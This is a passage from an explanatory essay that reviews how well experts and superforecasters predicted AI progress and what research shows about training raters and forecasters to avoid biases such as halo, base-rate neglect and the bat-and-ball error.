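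People who measure AI capability can also underestimate how fast it will improve. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reports that software forecasts made on 14 January seemed much too conservative a month later. The same researcher had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how the researcher first concluded that this forecast had failed, then found the case more ambiguous. Forecasts like this are harder to score than forecasts of test results.

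### Virologists' forecasts about AI

Specialists have also given late dates for capabilities AI already had or was about to gain. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about when AI would reach certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Most experts thought these capabilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team.

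*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those averages cover different questions, but o3 also beat 94% of the virologists when they answered the same ones. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* dates the first model to beat the median virologist to February 2024. The experts expected AI to match a top team years later than it did, but they may still have been right about the AI of 2024, because matching a top team is harder than beating the median virologist.

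The error matters for estimates of risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had certain capabilities, including this one. A government that accepted the experts' dates might have planned for the lower risk for several years too long. Neither probability can yet be checked against outcomes, and a good score on written questions does not mean that AI can help a novice do the laboratory work.

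### Which group has the best record?

AI specialists have done better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks, and both have generally done better than the public. Steinhardt ranked the forecasts available in 2023, putting Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. In the first LEAP surveys, experts predicted more progress than the public in 71% of 68 forecasts and less in 21%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed little, so technical knowledge of AI gave no obvious advantage within the panel.

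Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts. In 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to reach the eight-hour horizon in 2028, while the median expert expected it in 2030 and the public in 2037. If AI reaches that horizon before 2028, the superforecasters' estimate will have been closer than the experts'. Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society more than experts had since the first survey.

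Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that a reader would have done well to take their predictions for the next six months and allow six to 18 months instead. But the claims quoted by Murphy and colleagues vary widely in their dates and precision, and the table shows that few have reached their predicted dates.

| Who, and when | Claim | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
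| Elon Musk of xAI, December 2024 | AI would increasingly likely exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025 | AI still failed at many things people can do |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2025 | His company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI claimed a solution after about 20 months |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2025 | AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | The period has not ended |
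| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | Artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Trump's second term | The term ends in January 2029 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, of which mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The median LEAP expert had given only a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one by 2030, and Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's solution holds up, Hassabis was nearly right about the date but wrong about which company would solve it. Hassabis, who knew about his company's unpublished work, would then have been more accurate on this question than the panel.

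Comparing leaders with the panel's answers on general progress is harder, because Murphy and colleagues misinterpreted those answers. They report that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI able to write prize-winning novels and outdo any software engineer. But as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, the survey asked respondents to estimate what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

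### Forecasts that were too early

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do the work better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists, and they still are. AI programs became good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton may have estimated when AI could read scans and used that as the date when it could do the whole job.

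Executives have made similar errors. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would do 90% of coding within six months, a prediction one LEAP expert called a "fantastic dud". Another pointed to Musk's long history of premature claims about driverless cars. Murphy and colleagues found that several forecasters cited such failures as reasons to discount company leaders' claims.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within three years. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's creators (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Progress that the scenario expected in a year therefore took about 18 months by the first estimate and 16 by the second. Several of the scenario's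 predictions were too high, but not all.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic, according to Todd) |

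Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure was 58% to 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, which they preferred, and a mean of 75% when they counted each prediction separately. Their predictions about how much AI speeds up AI research look worse because they now think AI helped less at the start than they had assumed. Progress from the corrected starting point may have been as fast as they expected.

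Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the actual score was 81%. But the respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half of the actual figure.

### Test scores and the wider economy

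Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue as well as AI test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Both results are possible because $100 billion, though huge for two young companies, is a tiny part of the world economy.

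Most forecasts about employment can't be checked yet. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The lack of a large effect so far is evidence against the early part of that time range, but it doesn't show that either forecast is wrong about 2030.

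Forecasters' apparent underestimate of AI's use at work may reflect a faulty starting figure. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues explain that the panel saw a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, which the economists who produced it later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panel therefore expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, the share grew by about 40%. In that case, the panel overestimated growth, and underestimated the level because its starting figure was too low.

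### Do these errors show that forecasters answered an easier question?

Forecasts of test scores clearly tended to predict too little progress. But these errors are weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be very strong evidence of poor judgement. If a single breakthrough would produce all four or none, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. That is still a bad result, but competent forecasters will sometimes have one that bad.

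Scoring a forecast before its date also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. By September 2026 AI had already scored above 75% on FrontierMath, so a forecast of 75% for 2030 was too low. If AI had scored only 30%, nobody could yet have said that the forecast was too high. The Olympiad question can likewise already be scored because AI succeeded. If it had not, nobody could yet say whether a forecast of success in 2028 was too early. Reviewers should therefore give most weight to questions with a fixed date that has passed, such as MATH in June 2022 and SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, where the forecasts were wrong in opposite directions.

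Some errors may also come from reasonable forecasts, such as those Todd placed halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Suppose a forecaster expected a score to reach 60% if the faster rate lasted and 30% if the old rate returned, thought these equally likely, and forecast 45%. Her forecast would be 15 points too low if the faster rate lasted and 15 points too high if it didn't. Everyone who reasoned as she did would make the same error, because they were all uncertain about the same fact. This could explain much of the error in forecasts from 2025, but not the errors in Steinhardt's contest in June 2022 and June 2023, which came before the faster trend began.

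Forecasters also changed their minds in both directions. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates for artificial general intelligence further into the future during 2025. Everyone in its comparison who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who were simply slow to accept rapid progress would have moved their dates earlier in both periods.

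An error alone does not show how a forecaster reached the prediction. Someone who expected 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro may have extended a straight line, judged the problems by how hard programmers find them, expected progress to slow, or not known the latest result. The direction of the errors in Steinhardt's contest slightly supports the idea that forecasters judged by human difficulty. AI did better than expected at mathematics and exams, which are hard for people, and worse than expected at altered images, which people recognise easily. But it also did better than expected at the video test, which is easy for people, and four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern.

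The reasons forecasters give are more informative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster expects driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips to double every year, from 2.2% in 2027 to 17.3% in 2030, so he was plainly not extending a straight line. On the Millennium Prize Problems, many LEAP members with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. That record shows how hard the problems are for people, and it is relevant to AI only if they are hard for AI for similar reasons.

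Many forecasters also noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and payment, which they thought made a date of 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. The question was whether AI would solve a problem or substantially help to solve it. Unless the survey's rules required a prize, these forecasters were instead predicting when someone would be paid. Written reasons like these can't show that a forecaster answered an easier question without noticing, but they can help researchers choose which easier questions to ask a separate group.

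## Does training people remove the errors?

A company that finds its raters rewarding confident wording may try to teach them to judge better. Psychologists have mostly used four methods to reduce such errors: warning people about a bias, teaching a general rule, giving raters a shared standard with worked examples, and letting people practise with feedback. Real courses usually combine several of these, so it is often unclear which method helped.

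To be of much use, a course has to produce gains that last beyond the test at the end and carry over to problems it didn't cover, which psychologists call transfer. Transfer matters especially for people who rate AI answers, because the same rater may see a question about kidney disease and then one about tax law.

### Does a warning help?

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that simply telling people about a bias is the cheapest method of training and the least effective. A company could do this by adding a line to its guidelines saying that long, confident answers are not always accurate. But a warning works only if people notice when they are making the error. The rater with the cardiology question could agree with the warning and still believe that, in this case, she had judged the answer on its accuracy.

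Even a rater who remembers the warning doesn't know how much to change her score. Kahneman expects that such corrections will usually be too small, because people start from their first impression and adjust it. Corrections could also be too large. This may have happened in METR's survey, where its own employees, who knew the results of its first trial, reported smaller gains from AI than any other group.

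### Do people apply a general rule they have learned?

Statistics courses teach rules that would prevent many of the errors psychologists study. Kahneman thinks the courses don't stop people from judging by resemblance, and help them avoid some of the resulting errors only when conditions are favourable. The psychology students who ignored base rates when guessing Tom W.'s field of study knew enough statistics to do better.

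The Linda problem makes it clearer what counts as favourable. Tversky and Kahneman gave two versions of it to students with different amounts of statistical education. In one, students ranked all eight statements about Linda by probability. In the other, students saw only the two statements about bank tellers and rated how probable each was. The table shows how many wrongly judged the longer statement more probable.

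| Statistical education | Ranked eight statements | Rated only the two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% of 88 students | 82% of 119 students |
| One or more courses | 90% of 53 students | Not tested |
| Several courses | 85% of 32 students | 36% of 64 students |

Training made almost no difference when the two statements were part of a longer list. When they appeared alone, training made a large difference, but more than a third of the trained students still got the answer wrong.

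In later interviews, both trained and untrained students had generally noticed that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but only the trained students saw that this determines which is more probable. Tversky and Kahneman also gave 58 untrained students one argument for each answer, and 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing than the valid one. The training may therefore have taught people which of the two considerations should take priority.

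But nobody had randomly assigned these students to study statistics. The 64 trained students were graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and the untrained students who saw the same version were undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, so some of the gap between 82% and 36% could reflect age or ability.

Agnoli and Krantz (1989), in *Suppressing natural heuristics by formal instruction*, avoided much of this difficulty by teaching the rule themselves. They gave a brief lesson on the logic of sets, which explains why a group can't be smaller than a part of it. According to Kahneman, the lesson improved people's answers to a simple version of the Linda problem, which fits his claim about favourable conditions.

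People also use statistical rules for some subjects more than others. Kahneman describes experiments in which Richard Nisbett, David Krantz and colleagues gave people problems with the same structure but different subjects. People often reasoned statistically about games of chance and sometimes about sport, but rarely about an individual's psychology. Someone who knows not to judge a roulette wheel by one spin may still judge a chatbot by one answer, particularly if she thinks of it as a kind of person.

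Professional education has the same limits. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which philosophers trained in logic were as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as academics without that training. In another, both doctors and patients changed which treatment they preferred when researchers described the same results as survival rates instead of death rates.

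More recent work is more encouraging about rules. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) tested whether a short lesson helps people correct a wrong intuition or gives them a right one. They explained the logic of base-rate and conjunction problems, then had people answer each new problem twice, first quickly and then after reflection. The lesson improved even the quick answers, and the benefit lasted at least two months. Evidently, people can learn to recognise a type of problem so well that the right answer comes to mind first. However, the new problems were of the same types as those in the lesson, so this was an easier test of transfer than a rater's ordinary work.

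A rule may also be too hard to apply in one's head. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments on growing series of numbers, explaining exponential growth didn't improve people's predictions. Multiplying by 2.7 five times is harder to do mentally than checking whether one group contains another.

### Practice on a computer game

Morewedge and colleagues combined rules with practice and feedback in two computer games for an American intelligence research agency. In the first, the player looks for a missing neighbour and must make decisions with little evidence. After each level, the player gets an explanation of the biases the game was designed to provoke, feedback on how biased their own decisions were, and more exercises. Other participants watched a half-hour video that explained the same biases and how to avoid them but offered no practice.

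The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video and tested them before the training, straight after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later. Scores ranged from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (only biased answers). In the first experiment, 243 people completed the session. It covered biases including confirmation bias, which is looking mainly for evidence that fits what you already believe. The second experiment had 238 people and covered different biases, including judging probability by resemblance, as people did for Tom W. and Linda. The table shows how far the average bias scores fell.

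| Training | Straight after | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for a session of an hour or less. Scores for judging by resemblance alone were a little over one standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary) lower 12 weeks after either the game or the video.

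People who watched the video became better than the players at recognising the biases and telling them apart. In the first experiment, the viewers' average score on a test of this rose from 35 to 69, while the players' rose from 36 to 59. Yet the players, who knew less about the biases, became less biased in their own decisions than the viewers. This supports what Chang and colleagues concluded about warnings.

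The benefit carried over to some untaught problems. The tests covered six forms of confirmation bias, and the game taught three of them. Two months later, players still did better than before on the other three, with no reliable difference between the taught and untaught forms.

The study has no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. The comparison between the game and the video avoids this problem, but the game took about twice as long as the video. In both experiments, about a fifth of the people who finished the first session did not complete the later test, and they may have been those who had learned least. Several of the researchers had helped make the games, but another team analysed the data independently and confirmed the figures.

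People who know they are taking a test of bias may be more careful than usual. Sellier and colleagues (2019) therefore tried one of the games on business students without telling them that a later exercise was a test. According to the study's abstract, which Bownds (2019) quotes in *training to reduce cognitive biases*, 290 graduate students on three professional programmes worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Some happened to be trained before the case, and the rest afterwards. Those trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the worse solution, which confirmed the initial hypothesis. For example, if 70% of the untrained students had chosen it, about 50% of the trained ones would have.

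PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* cautions that this is a single field experiment. It is still better evidence about behaviour at work than a questionnaire, because nothing in the case indicated to the students that their training was relevant. The trained students also chose the best solution more often, which counts against the worry that training makes people abandon useful rules of thumb. But the game had taught them about the same bias that the case was designed to provoke, so a rater misled by confident wording would need training on that error.

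### Can an hour's course improve forecasts?

The best evidence about training forecasters comes from four yearly tournaments that the American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or a course of less than an hour. The course taught forecasters to look for comparison classes, average independent estimates, revise a forecast when new evidence arrived and watch for common biases. A comparison class is a set of similar past cases that supplies a base rate. For example, to estimate how likely a government is to fall this year, a forecaster could first check how often similar governments fall.

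Each year the forecasters chose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no question, someone who gives probability *p* to the outcome that occurs scores

2 × (1 − p)²

so 0 is perfect, always saying 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2.

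| Tournament | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Training improved forecasters' accuracy slightly in every year. In the second tournament, the untrained forecasters' accuracy was equivalent to always giving a 56% probability to what later happened, compared with 59% for the trained forecasters. The trained group was ahead at the start and end of each tournament, so the benefit lasted for months.

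Experience alone did not help the way training did. In the second tournament, untrained people who had already forecast for a year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. The experienced group had been able to see their scores and ranks throughout. Forecasters can learn from a score how well they did but not what they should have done differently, and a bad score on a question about a coup or a missile test may just be bad luck.

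In the last tournament, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used. Their average score was better when they cited comparison classes, the information that people neglected in the case of Tom W., than when they cited none of the principles (0.17 against 0.37, where lower is better). But the forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and questions with an obvious one may be easier. Trained people also revised their forecasts more often. In the third tournament they made an average of 4.27 forecasts per question, against 1.90 for untrained people, so some of their advantage probably came from keeping up with events.

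None of this shows how much the course would improve forecasts about AI. The tournament questions were about politics and economics over a few months, and similar events had often happened before. With AI, forecasters may disagree about which past cases are similar. Some noted that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium Prize Problem in 25 years, but that may have been the wrong comparison. Superforecasters had done well in tournaments of this kind, yet they gave low probabilities to several AI results that soon followed.

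### Can raters learn a shared standard?

Like people who rate AI answers, managers who assess employees give scores on several criteria, often without a clear idea of what a 3 or a 5 should mean. In two large samples of workplace ratings, Scullen and colleagues (2000) attributed an average of 58% of the variation to the individual rater's habits.

Frame-of-reference training is meant to give all raters the same standard. A trainer defines each criterion and describes behaviour that deserves a low, medium or high mark. The trainees then watch a video of someone at work and rate that person's performance. They compare their marks, and the trainer explains which mark experts would have given and why. The course may take 45 minutes.

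Two reviews have pooled the experiments on frame-of-reference training. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared it with three other kinds of training, including one that warns raters about common errors. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, covered more than four times as many studies and confirmed that it makes ratings more accurate. It is the best-established of the four methods because so many experiments support it.

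Practice seems to be an important part of the course. *Rater training* (2017) describes an experiment that separated the course's components and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. It also notes that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy for a course to look successful. In many of these experiments, students rated videos straight after the course, so the results are a poor guide to how managers would rate colleagues a year later.

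Researchers in these studies have no direct measurement of how good an employee is, so they judge trainees' accuracy by comparing their marks with marks that experts have agreed on. If the experts share a bias, the course will teach it. Suppose a company builds its worked examples from the judgements of specialists who like headings and firm wording. Its raters will learn to prefer these features too, and they will agree with one another more than before. The company will mistake their closer agreement with the specialists for greater accuracy.

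### How a warning about halo can backfire

The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of someone determines every mark, so that a pleasant employee also gets a high score for punctuality. Kahneman and Ritov's ratings of public causes may be an example. For many years, courses for appraisers tried to prevent the halo effect by telling raters not to give a person similar marks for every quality.

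Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested such a course. She randomly assigned 108 people to a course about rating errors, a course about accuracy, both or neither. The accuracy course, which was similar to frame-of-reference training, familiarised people with the rating scale and told them which behaviour to look for. Everyone then rated videotaped performances whose correct scores she had established in advance.

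The course about errors reduced halo but did not change accuracy. The accuracy course made ratings more accurate, but people who took both courses did worse than people who took only the accuracy course. Bernardin and Pence (1980) had already reported in *Effects of Rater Training* that training raters to avoid errors such as halo made their ratings less accurate. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* summarises several experiments and reports that error training had virtually no effect on accuracy.

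Training can reduce halo while making ratings less accurate. Suppose an AI answer deserves 7 for accuracy, 7 for clarity and 6 for completeness, and a rater gives it 7 for all three. Only her completeness mark is wrong, by one point. After a course that criticises uniform marks, she gives it 8, 6 and 4. Her marks now vary more, so she shows less halo, but they are wrong by four points in total. Good qualities often do occur together, and the course taught her to vary her marks without helping her judge the answer better.

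### Learning to recognise AI-written text

Training people to judge AI outputs requires a task with a known right answer. Deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text is one such task, because the experimenter knows who wrote each text. People find this hard, and an obvious easier question is whether the text sounds human.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, studied the cues people use to judge whether a language model wrote a text. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions of the kind people write for dating sites, job profiles and holiday lettings. They could not reliably tell which ones a language model had written. They tended to think that a person had written a text if it used "I" or contractions such as "don't", or mentioned family, but these cues were poor guides. Because the errors were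 systematic, they could be exploited. The researchers used the cues to choose AI-written texts that would seem human, and people judged these to be human more often than texts that people had actually written.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether quick training helps people tell machine-written text from human-written text. Without training, people did no better than chance at recognising the output of GPT-3, a leading model at the time. The study tried three kinds of training: detailed instructions, examples with explanations, and pairs of human and machine texts to compare. The best result was 55% correct, where guessing gives 50%, and the improvement was not reliable across stories, news articles and recipes. People often gave contradictory reasons for their answers, with some citing as signs of a machine the same features that others cited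 as signs of a person.

By contrast, *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found people who were extremely good at it without special training. Paid participants read 300 non-fiction articles and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been rewritten to disguise them. These users looked for words that language models overuse, but also considered how formal, original and clear the writing was.

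The majority vote slightly overstates the individuals' accuracy. If five people err independently and each is right 93% of the time, their majority will be wrong about once in 300 articles. Even so, 93% is far above the 55% in Clark and colleagues' study.

Long practice may work where a short lesson fails, because someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that the result is AI-written and so gets a correctly labelled example every time. But the researchers did not assign these people to use ChatGPT, and those who write a great deal or pay unusual attention to style may be both more likely to use it often and better at spotting its habits. The two studies also used different models. Clark and colleagues tested people on texts from GPT-3, while Russell and colleagues used texts from GPT-4o, Claude and o1, and the later models' style may have been easier to recognise. To separate these explanations,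 researchers would have to randomly assign some people to months of regular use and then test everyone on the same texts.

In a shorter experiment, reported in *Humans Can Learn to Detect AI-Generated Texts, or at Least Learn When They Can't* (2025), Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right. This group became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to whether they were correct. People without feedback made the most errors when they felt surest. Practice with feedback can therefore help even people who did not choose to become heavy users, although one experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it applies to the next model.

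### Would training help people who rate AI answers?

Someone who can recognise AI-written text can't necessarily tell whether it is true. The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study had learned the style of certain models, but a rater comparing two AI answers already knows that a machine wrote both. The evidence about appraisers and forecasters is also indirect, because neither group was judging AI answers.

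The halo experiments suggest one way rater training could go wrong. In the invented experiment on wording described earlier, raters accepted 70% of true answers and 40% of false ones when the wording was plain, and 80% and 60% when it was assertive. Suppose a course teaches them to be suspicious of assertive wording, and they now accept 65% of true assertive answers and 45% of false ones. On average, assertive wording no longer makes them more likely to accept an answer. But they still judge only 60% of assertive answers correctly, as before, because they now reject more of the true answers as well as more of the false ones.

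A course like this could still be useful to a developer, because a reward model trained on these raters' choices would be less likely to favour assertive wording. The course would not help someone who needs to know which answers are false. Researchers who test a course for raters should therefore report both how much the cue affects raters' judgements and how well raters tell true answers from false ones. They should also use new topics and repeat the test some weeks later.

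Training in general rules can't supply missing knowledge either. A rater who fully understands substitution may realise she was judging how sure the cardiology answer sounds, but she still won't know which drug is safer. If her employer allows it, she could give a less confident rating or pass the question to someone else.

Feedback is harder to provide on AI answers than on who wrote a text, because a specialist has to establish the right answer. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters give reliable probabilities for rain, which they can check the next day, but are overconfident about general knowledge. A company could give its raters similar feedback by mixing answers that specialists have already checked into the ordinary work and telling raters how they did. The main expense would be the specialists' time. The specialists would have to check the facts independently,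 because raters who learn from feedback will also learn any mistakes in it.

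## When do raters and experts correct themselves?

A rater who has begun to answer an easier question can still correct herself. The rater with the cardiology question would first have to sense a problem with trusting the answer that sounded surer. She would then need to know, or be able to find out, which drug is safer for failing kidneys. She would also need time and a reason to check. Finally, she would have to change her verdict enough, with her first impression still in mind.

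The error remains if any of these four conditions is missing. Suppose half of all raters sense a problem, 40% of those can find the relevant fact, 80% of those have the time and motive to use it, and half of those adjust far enough. Only 8% end up with the right score (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5). A warning that made every rater suspicious would raise this to 16%. Giving the missing fact to every rater who senses a problem would raise it to 20%. A company should therefore find out which of these conditions its raters fail to meet before deciding how to help them.

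### What helps people catch an error?

According to Kahneman, people are worse at catching their own intuitive errors when they are short of time, handling a second task at the same time, in a good mood, or working at the wrong time of day (evening for morning people, morning for evening people). Intelligent people catch more of these errors, as do people who enjoy thinking and people who have met statistical ideas before.

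People are also more likely to notice they have neglected something if the situation reminds them of it. Nothing in the question about Tom W. hinted that the size of each field mattered, and few if any of the psychology students allowed for it. In experiments with stronger reminders, people did use base rates but corrected too little, which Kahneman expects of corrections in general. For example, if confident wording has added 3 points to a rater's score and she takes 1 off, the score is still 2 points too high.

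A rating form can remind raters what to look for, as Hosking and colleagues' checklist of errors did.

Money is a less reliable way to get people to correct themselves. Kahneman accepts that high stakes make people try harder, but they may put the extra effort into defending a decision already made. Too much thought also makes people less accurate at some judgements, such as predicting their own future tastes.

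### Do people sense that their answer is wrong?

The bat-and-ball puzzle is a convenient test because almost everyone knows enough arithmetic to solve it. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. People who answer 10 cents may have read "$1 more than the ball" as "$1".

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013), compared the bat-and-ball puzzle with a version that has the same structure but doesn't tempt people to substitute an easier question. If the bat costs $1, for example, 10 cents is the right answer. People were less confident in their wrong answer to the original than in their answer to the other version. This suggests they had some sense that something was wrong, contrary to the usual view that people don't notice they have switched questions.

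The result is about average confidence, which would fall even if only a third of the people had doubts. The words "more than" could also make people less sure just by making the puzzle harder to read. These people still gave the wrong answer, despite any doubts they had.

A company could still use raters' slight doubts by asking how sure they are and passing the unsure cases to a specialist. This works only if raters are less confident when they are wrong, so it would have failed with the Czech readers who judged AI-written text without feedback.

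### Why do strong hints fail?

Many people still give the wrong answer after an explicit hint. *The formation and revision of intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies, mostly of the bat-and-ball puzzle, with 72,310 participants. The table gives results from the paper as quoted in the blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023). The rows come from different groups of people, so small differences between them mean little.

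| What people were told | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 13% correct |
| "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" | 23% correct |
| That 10 cents is not the answer | 16 to 23 percentage points more correct than without the hint |
| To consider whether the answer could be $5 (in a version with prices 100 times higher) | 31% correct |
| That the answer is $5, and to enter it | 77% correct |

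Other warnings did no better on the whole, with effects ranging from a 9-point fall to a 17-point rise. Some people who first answered 10 cents found the right answer as soon as they learned that they were wrong, so they had just been careless. Many others still failed, and in some experiments most did. According to *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn’t Easy To Overcome*, 18% of people answered $10 even after being told to write down 5.

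Some of these people may not have read the instruction, or may have suspected a trick. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes another of the experiments, which inattention does not explain well. The researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said yes. A second group had to solve the puzzle first, and most of them arrived at those same two prices. Of those who did, three quarters answered yes to the same question. People can evidently do the subtraction, but having given their own answer interferes with it.

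More time doesn't solve the problem either. Meyer says that time pressure greatly reduces the number of correct answers, but that encouraging people to take longer has little effect. A company that gave its raters ten minutes per answer instead of three would remove time pressure but might leave other causes of error in place.

Meyer and Frederick suspect that people check their answer, but only approximately. With a ball at 10 cents and a bat at $1, the prices differ by 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar. If the total is still $1.10 but the bat costs 60 cents more than the ball, the same careless subtraction gives a ball at 50 cents and a bat at 60, which differ by only 10 cents. That is obviously wrong, and people are more likely to look for the right answer, 25 cents. In the researchers' experiments, the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 57% as the required difference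 shrank.

If raters check AI answers in the same way, they will catch absurd errors but miss those close to the right answer. For example, they would notice a dose a hundred times too high but might miss one that is double the correct amount. Nobody has tested this with Meyer and Frederick's method.

The bat-and-ball puzzle is an imperfect model of a rater's error, because a rater may have no calculation to look back on. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, notes that people often know they reached 10 cents by subtracting $1 from $1.10. They just don't realize that this calculation answers a different question.

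### Is it better to judge one answer or two?

People who see two things side by side sometimes notice what they would have missed in either one alone. Hsee (1998) demonstrated this in *Less Is Better* by asking 104 students to imagine a clearance sale and say how much they would pay for a dinnerware set. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two broken, and eight saucers, seven broken, so it had seven more usable pieces than the smaller set.

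| Set | Intact pieces | Broken pieces | Average price when people saw only this set | Average price when they saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 24 | 0 | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| Larger | 31 | 9 | $23.25 | $32.03 |

Among people who saw only one set, those shown the better one offered about $9 less. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 24 or 31 pieces is a lot, but everyone can see that a set has broken cups, so they judged the set by its broken cups instead of its number of usable pieces. People who saw both sets could compare the number of pieces, and the error disappeared.

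Traders make the same mistake with their own money. In an experiment that Kahneman describes, dealers and collectors bid on two sets of sports cards, one of which contained all the cards in the other plus a few in poor condition. When different people bid on each set, they offered an average of $4.05 for the smaller set and $1.82 for the larger. When the same people bid on both, they offered $2.89 for the smaller set and $3.32 for the larger. Experienced traders who saw only one set also made the error, but to a much lesser degree.

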